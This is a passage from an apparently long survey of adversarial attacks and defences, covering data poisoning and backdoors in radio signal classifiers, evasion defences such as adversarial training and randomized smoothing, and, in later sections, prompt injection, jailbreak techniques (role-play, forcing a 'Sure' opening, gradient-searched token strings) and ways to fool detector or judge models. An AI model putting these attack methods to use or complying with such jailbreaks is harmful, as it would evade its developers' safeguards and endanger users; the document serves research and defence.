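In Salmi and Bogucka's small dataset, 5% is 500 symbols. Half of RML2016.10a would give a training set of 110,000 recordings, and 5% of that is 5,500. Transmitting 5,500 recordings of 128 samples is easy because it takes only 0.7 seconds at a million samples a second, but getting them into the training set with the wrong label is hard.

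The people best placed to alter the training data are those who collect, label or store it, or who run the training. Outsiders would have a better chance if the data were crowdsourced. If 1,000 volunteers each contributed and labelled 110 recordings, an attacker would need to control 50 of their accounts to supply 5% of the data.

An attacker who altered a popular public dataset before its release could affect many models without approaching any of their owners. Sagduyu and colleagues warned in 2020 that there were too few real radio datasets and that research was clustering around the tasks they covered. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult in the real world because it requires control over the training process. That seems right for an outsider attacking a private radio dataset.

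### Poisoning over the air

Some radios keep learning while in use, so an outsider can poison their training data by transmitting. Sagduyu, Shi and Erpek (2019), in *Adversarial Deep Learning for Over-the-Air Spectrum Poisoning Attacks*, simulated a transmitter that listens briefly at the start of each time slot. A classifier uses the transmitter's recent power readings to decide whether the channel is idle, and the transmitter sends data if it is.

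The adversary can't see the classifier but can detect the acknowledgement that follows each successful transmission. It learns to predict from its own power readings which slots will end in an acknowledgement. It then transmits during the listening period of those slots, making an idle channel look busy.

If the transmitter is collecting data for retraining, the false readings become training examples. The labels can still be correct, because the simulation labels each slot by whether another user was really transmitting. The classifier therefore learns that a strong reading sometimes occurs when the channel is idle, and the transmitter begins to send data over other users' signals.

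| | Idle slots used successfully | Transmissions that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 98.96% | 96.94% |
| Poisoned retraining, no further attack | 87.27% | 60.76% |
| False readings during normal use | 3.13% | 75.00% |
| Jamming data with the same energy | 41.67% | 40.82% |

An evasion attack, which feeds the transmitter false readings during normal use, does far more damage to the transmitter's own traffic than poisoning does. But the adversary has to keep sending the false readings, whereas poisoning continues to cause errors after the adversary has stopped. The loss of 12 percentage points in the first column also understates the harm from poisoning. In a test of 500 slots, the poisoned transmitter sent data in 69 busy slots, compared with 2 in the test before the attack, so other users of the band would suffer interference too.

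### Finding and removing backdoors

Neural Cleanse, a widely used detection method, tries to reconstruct the trigger. For each class t, it searches for a mask m and a pattern p that turn any input into that class:

minimise over m and p: average over x of L(θ, (1 − m) · x + m · p, t) + λ‖m‖₁

The last term keeps the mask small. A class with a backdoor should need an unusually small mask, because the trigger is a shortcut to its label. Each class's index is the absolute difference between its mask size and the median mask size, divided by a measure of the typical deviation. An index above 2 is suspicious. If the median mask covers 100 pixels, the typical deviation is 15 and one class needs only 30 pixels, its index is 70/15, or about 4.7.

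Two other common methods examine individual inputs. STRIP mixes an incoming input with others and checks whether the label changes, since a strong trigger will keep producing the target label. Activation clustering compares the hidden-layer values of examples with the same label, because poisoned examples may form a separate group.

Salmi and Bogucka (2026), in *On the Vulnerability of Deep Automatic Modulation Classifiers to Explainable Backdoor Threats*, tested all three methods on radio backdoors:

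| Trigger | Neural Cleanse index | STRIP's detection confidence | Detection by activation clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint noise at random positions | 1.1 | 60% | 29.3% |
| Separate patterns for I and Q | 2.6 | 95% | 72.2% |
| Pattern placed where the model is most sensitive | 0.92 to 1.13 | 54% | 8.15% |

The last row shows their own attack, which succeeded 69% to 80% of the time against a convolutional network. Their amplifier backdoor also evaded all three methods. They argue that Neural Cleanse failed because it looks for a pattern that it can add to any signal, and clipping distortion has no such pattern. However, their two papers report the same Neural Cleanse range and almost the same STRIP result for two different attacks. Other researchers should repeat these tests before anyone relies on the figures.

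Davaslioglu and Sagduyu had more success with clustering, which separated clean from poisoned signals with over 98% accuracy when 80 recordings were poisoned. But they trained the final step on examples labeled as clean or poisoned, which a defender would rarely have.

The evidence for backdoor defences on image models is also weaker than it looks. Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that over 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, while only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet. Few papers covered clean-label attacks or an attacker who knew about the defence. The reviewers also ran more than 3,000 experiments, in which performance varied substantially with the test conditions and some defences did much worse than originally reported.

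Pruning is meant to remove a backdoor by deleting neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs. It suits networks like Gu and colleagues' sign detector, where some neurons responded only to the trigger. An attacker can counter pruning by training the backdoor into neurons that the network also needs for ordinary inputs. Retraining on clean data may not work either, since Vassilev and colleagues describe "latent" backdoors designed to survive retraining of a network's last few layers.

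The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, concludes that detection and removal are still difficult and calls for defences at every stage of the supply chain. One such defence is a provenance check, in which a developer records a cryptographic fingerprint of each file and later confirms that nobody has replaced it. This would catch a picture swapped on an expired domain, but not one that was already poisoned when the developer took the fingerprint.

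Other defences limit the damage without finding the altered examples. Deep Partition Aggregation divides the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each, and takes a vote. Suppose 100 models give 70 votes to the correct label and 20 to the runner-up. Each altered example can corrupt only one model, so 24 of them could at worst change the vote to 46 against 44, leaving the label correct. But if an attacker spread 5,500 altered recordings evenly across the 100 parts, each model would train on 55 of them, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

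## How well do the defences work?

Deep Partition Aggregation limits the harm from altered training data, but it does not protect against an attacker who alters the inputs to a trained model. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual defences against these evasion attacks. Some train the classifier to label adversarial examples correctly, some use a second model to detect and reject them, and others try to remove the perturbation before classification. A fair test of any defence needs an adaptive attacker, who knows about the defence and designs the attack to defeat it.

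### Adversarial training

Ordinary training lowers the loss on examples as they are. Adversarial training lowers it on the worst version of each example that an attacker could make within a limit:

minimise over θ: average over examples (x, y) of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The defender chooses parameters that minimise the highest loss an attacker can cause by perturbing the inputs. For each batch, Mądry and colleagues' training program runs PGD to find a damaging perturbation for every example, then updates the parameters to reduce the loss on the perturbed examples.

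Each PGD step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step. With ten PGD steps, each batch needs 11 gradient calculations instead of one, so training takes roughly 11 times as long.

Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean inputs. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without adversarial training, then attacked both versions with an L∞ limit of 8/255. The Square attack in the table is a black-box method that changes random square blocks of the picture and uses only the model's scores.

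| Attack | Accuracy after ordinary training | Accuracy after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.07% | 82.60% |
| PGD, with full knowledge | 2.25% | 51.59% |
| Square attack | 42.67% | 81.32% |

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. If an attacker uses PGD on a share a of the inputs, the ordinary network's overall accuracy is 93.07 − 90.82a per cent and the adversarially trained network's is 82.60 − 31.01a per cent. These are equal when a is about 0.175, so the ordinary network makes fewer errors unless the attacker perturbs more than about one input in six. This comparison weights all errors equally, although one error on a stop sign can matter more than many errors elsewhere.

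Adversarial training also protects mainly against the kind of perturbation it used. Owfi and colleagues call it the most widely adopted defence for modulation classifiers, but say it often fails against attacks that were absent from training. For example, in *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a modulation classifier on PGD examples, which left it with about 63.5% accuracy on clean signals. Its accuracy fell to 32% under the Carlini-Wagner attack and 30% under DeepFool, which also looks for the smallest effective perturbation.

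### Defences that hide the gradient

Many alternatives to adversarial training looked better at first because they made the gradient useless to an attacker. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of eight brightness levels before classifying the picture. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient of the loss is zero almost everywhere. FGSM and PGD rely on that gradient, so they fail to find adversarial examples even though they still exist.

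An attacker who knows that a defence rounds its inputs can ignore the rounding when computing the gradient and include it when checking whether the attack works. Other defences change each input at random, which makes the gradient noisy. The attacker can average the gradient over many random draws, a method called expectation over transformation. Some defences pass the input through so many steps that the gradient shrinks almost to zero or becomes enormous, and an attacker can replace those steps with a simpler approximation.

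Eykholt and colleagues report that in 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found most proposed defences hid gradients in one of these ways, usually without their designers realising it. Carlini and colleagues count more than 30 peer-reviewed defences that later analysis found ineffective. Breaking a single defence no longer counts as much of a research contribution, so researchers often break several in one paper, and in one case broke 13.

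*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) notes that algorithms such as PGD, which need little compute, break defences against adversarial examples more reliably than any person could. In most other areas of computer security, the best attacks depend on human ingenuity. But someone still has to choose the right objective for the algorithm to optimise, and a hidden gradient prevents that.

Test results can reveal that an attack was too weak to test a defence properly. A black-box attack should not beat a white-box attack with the same limit on perturbation size, and taking more steps should not make an attack weaker. Accuracy should also fall to zero as the limit grows, because a large enough perturbation can replace the whole input. If any of these checks fails, the tester should suspect the attack before crediting the defence.

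### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020 as a standard test that requires no tuning. It runs four attacks on every picture:

- two versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes and use different losses
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label
- the Square attack, which needs no gradient and so can expose a defence that hides it

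AutoAttack runs four attacks on a classifier, and a picture counts towards robust accuracy only if the classifier labels it correctly under all four. Croce and Hein used it to test more than 50 published models and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in every case but one, often by more than ten percentage points.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Its main L∞ limits are 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. In 2024, Amini and co-workers reported records of 75.3% on CIFAR-10 and 62.1% on ImageNet with a method called MeanSparse. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues' network had scored 45.8% on CIFAR-10 under twenty steps of PGD, an easier test than AutoAttack. The best result rose by about 30 percentage points in seven years.

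Much of the gain came from larger networks and huge numbers of computer-generated training pictures, but this approach seems to have a ceiling. Bartoldson and co-workers, who set the previous CIFAR-10 record of 73.7%, predicted that robust accuracy would level off at about 90%. They found that people also get about 90% of the attacked pictures right. In a picture of only 32 by 32 pixels, a perturbation within the limit can sometimes change what a person sees, so the original label no longer fits.

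AutoAttack makes it harder to publish inflated robustness figures. But because it is a fixed set of attacks, it does not adapt to a defence with unusual parts, such as a detector that rejects suspicious inputs, so doing well against it is a minimum requirement.

### AI agents that break defences

Designing an adaptive attack takes an expert's time, so it is a natural job to automate. Carlini and colleagues built AutoAdvExBench to measure how well AI agents do it. The agent receives the paper and code for a defence and must produce images that fool the defended classifier.

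A search of 612,495 papers found 211 that described sufficiently different defences and had public code. Most of the code still would not run after a few hours' work, often because it relied on outdated software. The final set contains 51 implementations from 46 papers, plus 24 simplified versions from a self-study course.

In the published conference version, Carlini and colleagues give the share of defences that the agents broke:

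| Agent | Course exercises | Researchers' own code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

The two Claude models were almost equally good at the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many defences in the original code. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to come from working with real research software. The 63% of defences that survived the best ensemble may still be unsound, because an agent may have failed to get the code working or to understand it. A successful attack doesn't always break a defence definitively either, since the benchmark may run a simplified version of the defence or use poor settings.

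Some of the defences already had published attacks, which the models could have seen in training. This probably made little difference, because in an earlier round of tests, giving an agent the attack paper for a defence did not significantly raise its success rate. Both models are now several generations old, so current agents can probably break more of the defences. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents have since discovered algorithms that attack language models more effectively than earlier methods, and proposes such automated search as the minimum test for any new defence.

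### Randomized smoothing

Unlike a test, randomized smoothing provides a guarantee against every perturbation up to a certain size, including those from attacks that nobody has invented yet. It turns an ordinary classifier f into a smoothed one:

g(x) = the class that f(x + η) returns most often

Here η is random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, added separately to each number in the input. In practice, the defender classifies many noisy copies of a picture and picks the most common label. The original classifier has to work on noisy pictures, so the defender usually trains it on them.

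Suppose the most common class has probability p. When an attacker adds a perturbation δ, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves by δ. If δ is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the vote can't change much. Even in the worst case, the class keeps a probability of at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂ / σ )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The class still wins the vote as long as this is above one half, which is true for every perturbation with an L2 size below

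R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

The certified radius is R = σΦ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.25 and p of at least 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is at least 1.28, so R is at least 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that this formula gives the largest radius anyone can guarantee from σ and p alone.

The defender can only estimate p by sampling, which also limits the radius. If all n noisy copies get the same label, the defender can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.001^(1/n). For 100,000 copies this is 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 0.95 when σ = 0.25. More noise would extend the radius but make the picture harder to classify, and at σ = 0.25 the noise already has a standard deviation of a quarter of the full brightness range.

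A radius of 0.32 is small. Spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture, it allows each to change by about 1.5 brightness steps. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, it allows only about a fifth of a step. The standard CIFAR-10 test allows every number to change by eight steps, which amounts to more than five times the radius in L2 size. Turning a single pixel from black to white also exceeds the radius more than fivefold, so the guarantee does not cover stickers or patches. It also doesn't cover ordinary changes such as a tilted sign, which alter many pixels by large amounts.

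The guarantee is only that the label will stay the same, so a wrong label can also have a certified radius. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of inputs that are correctly labelled and certified. Cohen and co-workers reached 49% on ImageNet for a radius of 0.5.

### Smoothing radio signals

*Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* applies smoothing to VT-CNN2, adding ten or more noisy copies of each recording to the training set. With small amounts of noise (σ of 0.001 or 0.005), the classifier was more accurate than the original at every attack strength tested, but too much noise lowered accuracy. Part of the gain may come from the extra training data rather than from resistance to attacks, because the network has more parameters than the original training set has recordings.

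The smoothed classifier labels 20 noisy copies of a signal, takes a majority vote, and abstains if the result is too close. In one example, an attacker had disguised a QAM64 signal as QAM16. The classifier labelled 14 copies QAM64 and six QAM16. A fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven 11.5% of the time, above the 5% cut-off, so the classifier abstained even though the majority was right. In another example, it labelled all 20 copies of a disguised QAM64 signal correctly and returned that label.

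The paper describes the accepted label as certified with 95% confidence, but this means only that the same class would probably win if the classifier took more copies. It does not establish how large a perturbation the classifier can withstand. Twenty votes out of 20 imply, with 95% confidence, that p is at least 0.86, so the formula for R gives a radius of about 1.1σ. The smoothing noise, spread over 256 numbers, has a typical L2 size of 16σ. The guarantee covers only perturbations at least about 23 dB weaker than the smoothing noise, which only slightly raises the noise already in the signal.

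The paper describes no attack designed to defeat the smoothing. An attacker who knew about it could average the gradient over noisy copies of the input, so the improved accuracy is only weak evidence of protection.

### Rejecting suspicious signals

A receiver that can't classify an attacked signal correctly may still detect that something is wrong. *A Neural Rejection System Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Radio Signal Classification* (Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that passes the values in VT-CNN2's last feature layer to a second classifier. The second classifier's score for each class depends on how close those values are to the values for training examples. A signal unlike any of the training examples gets a low score for every class, and the system rejects any signal whose highest score is below a threshold.

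Zhang and colleagues set the threshold so that the system rejected 10% of the clean signals it would otherwise have classified correctly. They then attacked it with universal perturbations, each computed from 50 recordings. The attacker knew about the defence and looked for perturbations that changed the label while keeping the highest score above the threshold. At a PNR of 0 dB, the system's accuracy was almost 20% higher than the undefended network's.

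*Vision Transformer with Adversarial Indicator Token against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), by the same group, introduced a transformer with a built-in detector and compared it with the rejection system. Against a stronger attack, which used PGD perturbations computed for each signal at a PNR of 0 dB, the rejection system missed almost all the altered signals, while the new detector caught 68% of them.

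The transformer has one output for the modulation and another for whether the signal has been attacked. Training combines the losses for both tasks:

loss = 0.1 × (modulation loss) + 0.9 × (detection loss)

Each loss covers both clean signals and PGD versions of them, so this is adversarial training with a detector added. The attacker in the tests knew about both outputs and kept changing the signal until the classifier mislabelled it and the detector no longer flagged it. Weaker attacks were easier to catch, with a detection rate of 80% at a PNR of −10 dB. More power presumably made it easier to fool both outputs at once.

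These are the best-tested radio results here, but a better attack might still lower the 68%. The attacker adds the two gradients with equal weight, so it may waste effort on an output it has already fooled. An attack that switched between the outputs as needed would be a useful test.

### Denoising

Liu and colleagues clean each signal before passing it to the classifier. They train a denoising network on mixtures of a clean signal x and random noise ε:

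x_t = t · x + (1 − t) · ε

The mixture ranges from all noise at t = 0 to all signal at t = 1. The network learns to recover the clean signal, x, from the mixture. To clean an incoming signal, the defender treats it as a mixture with a chosen value of t, and the network estimates x. A lower t makes the network remove more, including some of the real signal.

The effect of this choice on accuracy is large. The limits below are L∞ limits.

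| Chosen t | No attack | PGD, limit 0.1 | PGD, limit 0.2 | Momentum attack, limit 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 37.7% | 39.0% | 36.7% | 28.8% |
| 0.80 | 53.5% | 45.0% | 38.6% | 25.8% |
| 0.85 | 70.0% | 42.3% | 37.1% | 22.8% |
| 0.90 | 80.4% | 37.9% | 34.1% | 19.2% |

Liu and colleagues chose a setting of 0.85 because a defender wouldn't know which attack to expect. At that setting, robust accuracy under PGD was at least a fifth higher, in relative terms, than that of an adversarially trained classifier. The denoiser also took less time to train, at 1.21 hours on a graphics processor compared with 14.68 for adversarial training.

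The comparison may be unfair, because Liu and colleagues describe no attack computed through the denoiser. Their results also look like those of attacks aimed at the classifier alone. AutoAttack contains stronger versions of PGD, yet with a limit of 0.1, accuracy was higher under AutoAttack (46.7%) than under PGD (42.3%). The momentum attack, which is good at fooling models it was not computed on, reduced accuracy the most, to 34.6%. Doubling the limit, which quadruples the allowed power, reduced accuracy under PGD by only about five percentage points.

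An attacker who knows about the denoiser can treat it and the classifier as a single network. The denoiser runs once per signal and consists of ordinary differentiable layers, so nothing obvious prevents PGD from following the gradient through both. Until someone reports testing this attack, the figures show only how well denoising works against an attacker who doesn't know about it.

### Has defence research stalled?

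In 2024, Eykholt and colleagues argued that a decade of research had brought the field no closer to securing AI applications, beyond what additional training provides. This seems too pessimistic about classifiers, since the RobustBench record of 75% accuracy under AutoAttack is a large improvement on 46% under a weaker test. Their view is more reasonable about security, because an attacker who can choose among several inputs may need only one success. If each input has an independent 25% chance of fooling the classifier, at least one of three attempts will succeed 58% of the time. The record also covers only small changes to pixel values, and none of the radio defences above has comparable evidence behind it.

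Eykholt and colleagues blame unrealistic assumptions about attackers. Reviewers expect a defence to withstand an attacker who knows everything and can query the model without limit, but they rarely ask how an attacker would get that access. One example is a 2023 attack on software that flags improper access to patient records. Even when the attack assumed only partial knowledge, the attacker, a doctor or nurse, would have to know of 24,749 access requests in a week. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day would observe about 140 that week.

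Some researchers argue that defenders should be allowed to watch for an attack while the attacker is still preparing it, for example by looking for runs of nearly identical queries. A detector called Blacklight computes a short fingerprint of each query and raises an alarm when the fingerprint is too similar to one of the last 50. On an adversarially trained network, it caught the Square attack in 87 of 100 trials, after about 22 queries on average.

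It also detected PGD in 93 of 100 trials, but this result matters less because an attacker who has the model's parameters can run PGD on a private copy and submit only the finished image, as in a transfer attack.

The attacker can also hide the similar queries among harmless ones. With 35 harmless pictures between rounds, Blacklight still caught most attacks. Once the gap was longer than the detector's memory, the attacks almost always succeeded. An attack of seven rounds with 50 harmless queries in each gap would need 300 extra queries, which adds cost and delay but may not deter a determined attacker. A longer memory would force the attacker to send more harmless queries, but comparing queries across all customers could produce more false alarms.

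Calls to test defences against adaptive attacks are compatible with calls to test them against realistic ones. Testing a classifier against a fully informed attacker shows what happens if the system's other protections fail, and testing the whole system shows how likely that is.

### What the rest of the system adds

A classifier is usually one part of a larger system, and an attacker may have to get past the other parts too. Eykholt and colleagues mention Facebook's spam detection, where content reaches the learned detector only after a long series of checks for automated accounts, improper access and other malicious activity. An adversarial example that would fool the detector is useless if an earlier check blocks the account sending it.

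Using several sensors can help if one attack can't easily fool them all. This defence suits radio because the attacker's signal reaches each receiver through a different channel. If three receivers in different places classify the same signal and take a majority vote, the attacker has to fool two of them. Under the idealised assumption that the power needed is proportional to the number of receivers attacked, this takes twice the power. The attacker also has to estimate a second channel.

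Checks over time are less dependable. A transmitter often keeps the same modulation for many recordings, so an eavesdropper can classify 11 in a row and take the majority label. If an attack produces the same wrong label in 40% of recordings, independently, the majority label is wrong only 25% of the time. If it succeeds in 60% of recordings, the majority label is wrong 75% of the time. Voting therefore improves accuracy if the classifier is usually right under attack, but reduces it if the classifier is usually wrong. A car's memory for signs can help or hurt in a similar way. Errors from one repeated perturbation are also unlikely to be independent, which makes voting less useful.

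Human review works well for pictures, since a person will still recognise a stop sign when the classifier labels it a speed limit sign. But human review is too slow for emergency braking, and raw I/Q samples would not tell a reviewer much. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a radio receiver could respond to an alarm by switching to another method, such as one based on the signal's statistics, or by not decoding the signal at all.

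False alarms limit how much a person can check. Suppose a detector catches 68% of attacks and wrongly flags 10% of clean signals, and one signal in 1,000 is an attack. Out of 100,000 signals, it would catch 68 of the 100 attacks and raise 9,990 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real. A reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each alarm would need about 84 hours to check them all.

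## How do these attacks differ from prompt injection and jailbreaking?

To fool a classifier, an attacker changes the numbers that make up an image or a signal. Prompt injection and jailbreaking, the two best-known attacks on language models (the systems behind chatbots), usually consist of ordinary sentences.

Prompt injection means placing text in material that a language model reads, so that the model follows the text as an instruction. For example, the owner of a web page with a bread recipe might hide an instruction in it for AI systems to write a poem about the sea. If a user asks an AI assistant to summarise the page and the assistant writes the poem, the injection has worked.

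A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. For example, if a puzzle company trains its assistant never to reveal solutions, a user might get them by asking it to play a retired quizmaster reading from an old answer sheet. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but is often the victim in prompt injection.

### Instructions and data in one stream

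A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before the model answers, the application joins everything it needs into one sequence:

input = developer's instructions + user's request + retrieved documents

The model predicts the next token, adds it to the sequence and repeats. Nothing in the sequence reliably separates instructions from information. Vassilev and colleagues trace many weaknesses of language-model applications to this design and compare it to the flaw behind SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a field meant for, say, a name. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately, but they have no equally dependable method for language models. A developer can put tags around untrusted text or warn the model not to obey it, but the tags and the warning are only more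 tokens in the same sequence.

A classifier's parameters fix its task, and it treats everything in the input x as data, so it does not follow instructions placed there. An ordinary road-sign classifier processes a sticker with the words "this is a speed limit sign" as just another pattern of pixels. The attacker has to find a place where the boundary between classes that the model learned in training is wrong, and move the input across it.

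Jailbreaking has more in common with evasion than prompt injection does. Safety training teaches a model to refuse some requests and answer others, so the model learns a boundary, as a classifier does, and the attacker looks for a forbidden request that the model will answer. Some jailbreaks use inputs that the model can process but that its safety training did not cover, such as a request in a rare language or a forbidden word drawn in keyboard characters. Others make two of the model's training goals conflict, for example by telling it to start its answer with "Sure" or to stay in character.

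### Point by point

| | Evasion of an image or radio classifier | Prompt injection | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | continuous numbers (pixels, I/Q samples) | discrete text in a document, e-mail or web page | discrete text in the user's own prompt |
| Limit on the attacker | usually a cap on size, power or area | must reach something the model will read | almost none |
| What counts as success | a wrong label | the model carries out the planted instruction | the model produces forbidden content |
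| Skill and equipment | usually gradients or many queries, plus a printer or transmitter | often just the ability to write and post text | often just an account |
| Persistence | a sticker lasts until someone removes it, a radio perturbation only while the attacker transmits | lasts as long as the text stays in place | reusable until the developer changes the model or its filters |
| Evidence left behind | often only a wrong label | the planted text | the prompt and answer, if the provider keeps logs |
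| Consequence | whatever the system does with the label | whatever the model's tools and permissions allow | harmful content in the attacker's hands |
| Remedy | adversarial training, smoothing, additional sensors | fewer permissions, marking of untrusted text | safety training, filters, account bans |

An attacker can change pixel values by tiny amounts, and so can follow the classifier's gradient toward an image that it misclassifies. This kind of search is harder with text, because text changes in discrete steps and replacing one word can change the meaning of a whole sentence.

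Text attacks need much less expertise than attacks on image or radio classifiers. Rando, Zhang and colleagues noted in *Position* (2025) that manually written orders to ignore all previous instructions often worked. Someone attacking a radio classifier may need a software-defined radio, a surrogate model and an estimate of the channel. But some attacks on vision systems are also simple, such as the stripes that confuse stereo cameras.

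How long an attack keeps working depends partly on where the model runs. A company that hosts a chatbot can change it for every user at once, but a classifier inside a camera or radio stays the same until someone updates that device. Investigators can also read the text used in a prompt injection or jailbreak afterwards, but they may not recognise a faint perturbation.

The possible damage differs most for AI agents, which are language models that can use tools such as e-mail or a web browser. An attack can only make a modulation classifier return a different modulation, but it might make an agent forward private messages or run a command, because the agent's output is open-ended and software acts on it. Vassilev and colleagues therefore recommend designing systems to assume that the model will produce malicious output if malicious people can reach it. For example, an assistant that can read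 e-mail but not send it cannot forward a message, even if the injected text contains an instruction to do so. It is harder to restrict a driving system in this way, because it has to be able to brake.

### Jailbreak strings found by gradient search

An attacker can also compute a jailbreak. One common method adds a string of tokens to a forbidden request and looks for the string that makes a compliant opening most likely, because a model that has started to comply tends to continue:

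minimise over strings s: −ln P("Sure" | request + s)

The gradient helps even though text is discrete. Inside the model, each token is a vector of numbers, e. If token a stands at some position in the string, the effect of replacing it with token b is roughly

change in loss ≈ (e_b − e_a) · ∇L

where ∇L is the gradient with respect to the vector at that position. The program ranks the possible replacements, runs the model on the most promising ones, keeps the best and repeats.

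This is the linear approximation behind FGSM, but it is less accurate for text because replacing a token is always a large change. A string of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 allows a million single replacements. One gradient calculation can rank them all, but the best one may be far down the list. Rando and colleagues describe such searches as very inefficient and little better than random. The searches usually produce gibberish, which a filter can look for, although Vassilev and colleagues mention versions that keep the text plausible.

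The method comes directly from work on classifiers. Vassilev and colleagues name HotFlip, an attack on text classifiers, as one of its forerunners. Some strings are universal, meaning they work with many different requests. Like adversarial images, they also transfer from models with public parameters to closed ones.

People have been better than these programs at jailbreaking, whereas the programs have been better at attacking image classifiers. Rando and colleagues point to role-play, persuasion and long conversations, which are hard to express as a loss function. In *Claudini*, AI agents found algorithms that beat earlier ones. These may narrow the gap, but that result doesn't show that they beat skilled people.

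### The same trouble with defences

Defences in both fields tend to fail once attackers adapt to them. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial images. Developers of language models often use a second model to detect harmful prompts or answers. Vassilev and colleagues warn that attackers can fool this second model too, and that it may fail on the same inputs as the model it monitors. In March 2025, they judged that language models were still highly vulnerable to direct prompting attacks.

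SmoothLLM adapts randomized smoothing, a defence for image classifiers, to language models. It makes several randomly altered copies of a prompt, runs the model on each and combines the results. For images, smoothing provides a guarantee because the noise and the attacker's perturbation can be measured on the same scale. That guarantee does not cover a prompt that the attacker has completely reworded.

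Newer models have not removed the problem. The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* reports that when attackers had ten attempts, targeted prompt attacks succeeded at least once in more than 30% of test cases against Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, 30% over ten attempts would mean about 3.5% for each, so an attacker who can keep trying is much more likely to succeed. The Decoder also reports that OpenAI admitted prompt injection can probably never be ruled out completely.

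### Are attacks on language models harder to study?

Rando and colleagues argue that research on adversarial examples made slow progress even on simple problems, and that the language-model versions of these problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate.

Success against an image classifier is clearly defined as causing a wrong label with a perturbation that stays within a set limit, which keeps the altered image close to the original. Jailbreaking has no original input to stay close to, and the attacker may use any prompt because the model should never give certain answers, whatever the prompt. Some researchers even let the attacker retrain the model, which would make an attack on a classifier trivial. The lack of a limit also makes it difficult to rule out meaningless successes, such as getting a model to repeat harmful text that the prompt already contains.

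Evaluation is harder because someone must judge whether an answer is harmful, and researchers usually leave this to another language model. Rando and colleagues list several faults in these automatic judges. Many count anything except a refusal as a successful attack, even a harmless answer. Attackers can fool the judge as well as the target. A defence that filters answers in much the same way as the judge will get a nearly perfect score, though it may miss everything the judge misses. Testers must also check that the model is still useful, since a model can be made safe by having it refuse every request. Companies often change closed models without announcing it, so experiments on them may be impossible to repeat.

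These arguments are more convincing for jailbreaks than for prompt injection. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that the goal of an injection is often clear, because an agent either sent the e-mail or did not. The difficulty in testing injections is building a realistic set of tools and documents. Their comparison also uses the most clearly defined attacks on classifiers. Attacks that use stickers, umbrellas or projected patterns have no agreed limit on size or visibility, and success may mean either an error on a video frame or a wrong manoeuvre.

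Rando and colleagues also consider the objection that the field may only have moved from toy problems to real ones, which were always going to be harder. Researchers could set artificial limits for language models too, such as a fixed jailbreak length, but have mostly chosen not to. Another objection is that jailbreaks may be easier to prevent than adversarial examples, because a chatbot can always refuse to explain how to build a bomb, while a classifier must still recognise guacamole without ever giving that label to a cat. They reply that an attacker can divide a forbidden request into questions that each look harmless.

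They accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but say the worst case has barely improved. One working jailbreak shows that a worst case exists, even if the average figures are unreliable. Whether that matters depends on how much harm a single failure can do.

### Perturbed images and vision-language models

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. PaliGemma 2, a widely used open model, uses one network to convert the image into tokens, then puts them in a single sequence with the tokens of the written question. An attacker who controls the image therefore controls part of the prompt.

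NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* demonstrates an attack that uses no words. The model received a picture of a red traffic light and a fixed question, whether to stop or go, and answered "stop". The attacker knew the model's parameters and used PGD to minimise

loss = Z_stop − Z_go

where Z is the model's raw score for each word. After four steps "stop" was still ahead by 1.3. After eight steps "go" led by 4.2, and after twenty by 8.1, which makes "go" more than 3,000 times as likely as "stop" (e^8.1).

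This attack is ordinary evasion. The perturbation pushed the model's scores across a decision boundary, as it would in a classifier with one class for every token in the vocabulary. The picture contained no instruction for the model to read. The large number of classes gives the attacker more choice of outputs. For example, NVIDIA used the same method to make the model answer "eject", a word the designer of a stop-or-go system might not have planned for.

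The attack also has the usual weaknesses of evasion attacks carried out in front of a camera. NVIDIA confined the changes to a white square patch that imitated a sticker, and found that the result depended heavily on exact placement, lighting and camera noise. The company suggests training the patch with expectation over transformation, the method used to make the 3D-printed turtle.

An attacker can also use perturbed images for jailbreaking. Qi and co-workers used the mechanism of an evasion attack to jailbreak models, and a single adversarial image made the models comply with a wide range of harmful requests.

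### Signs that a model reads

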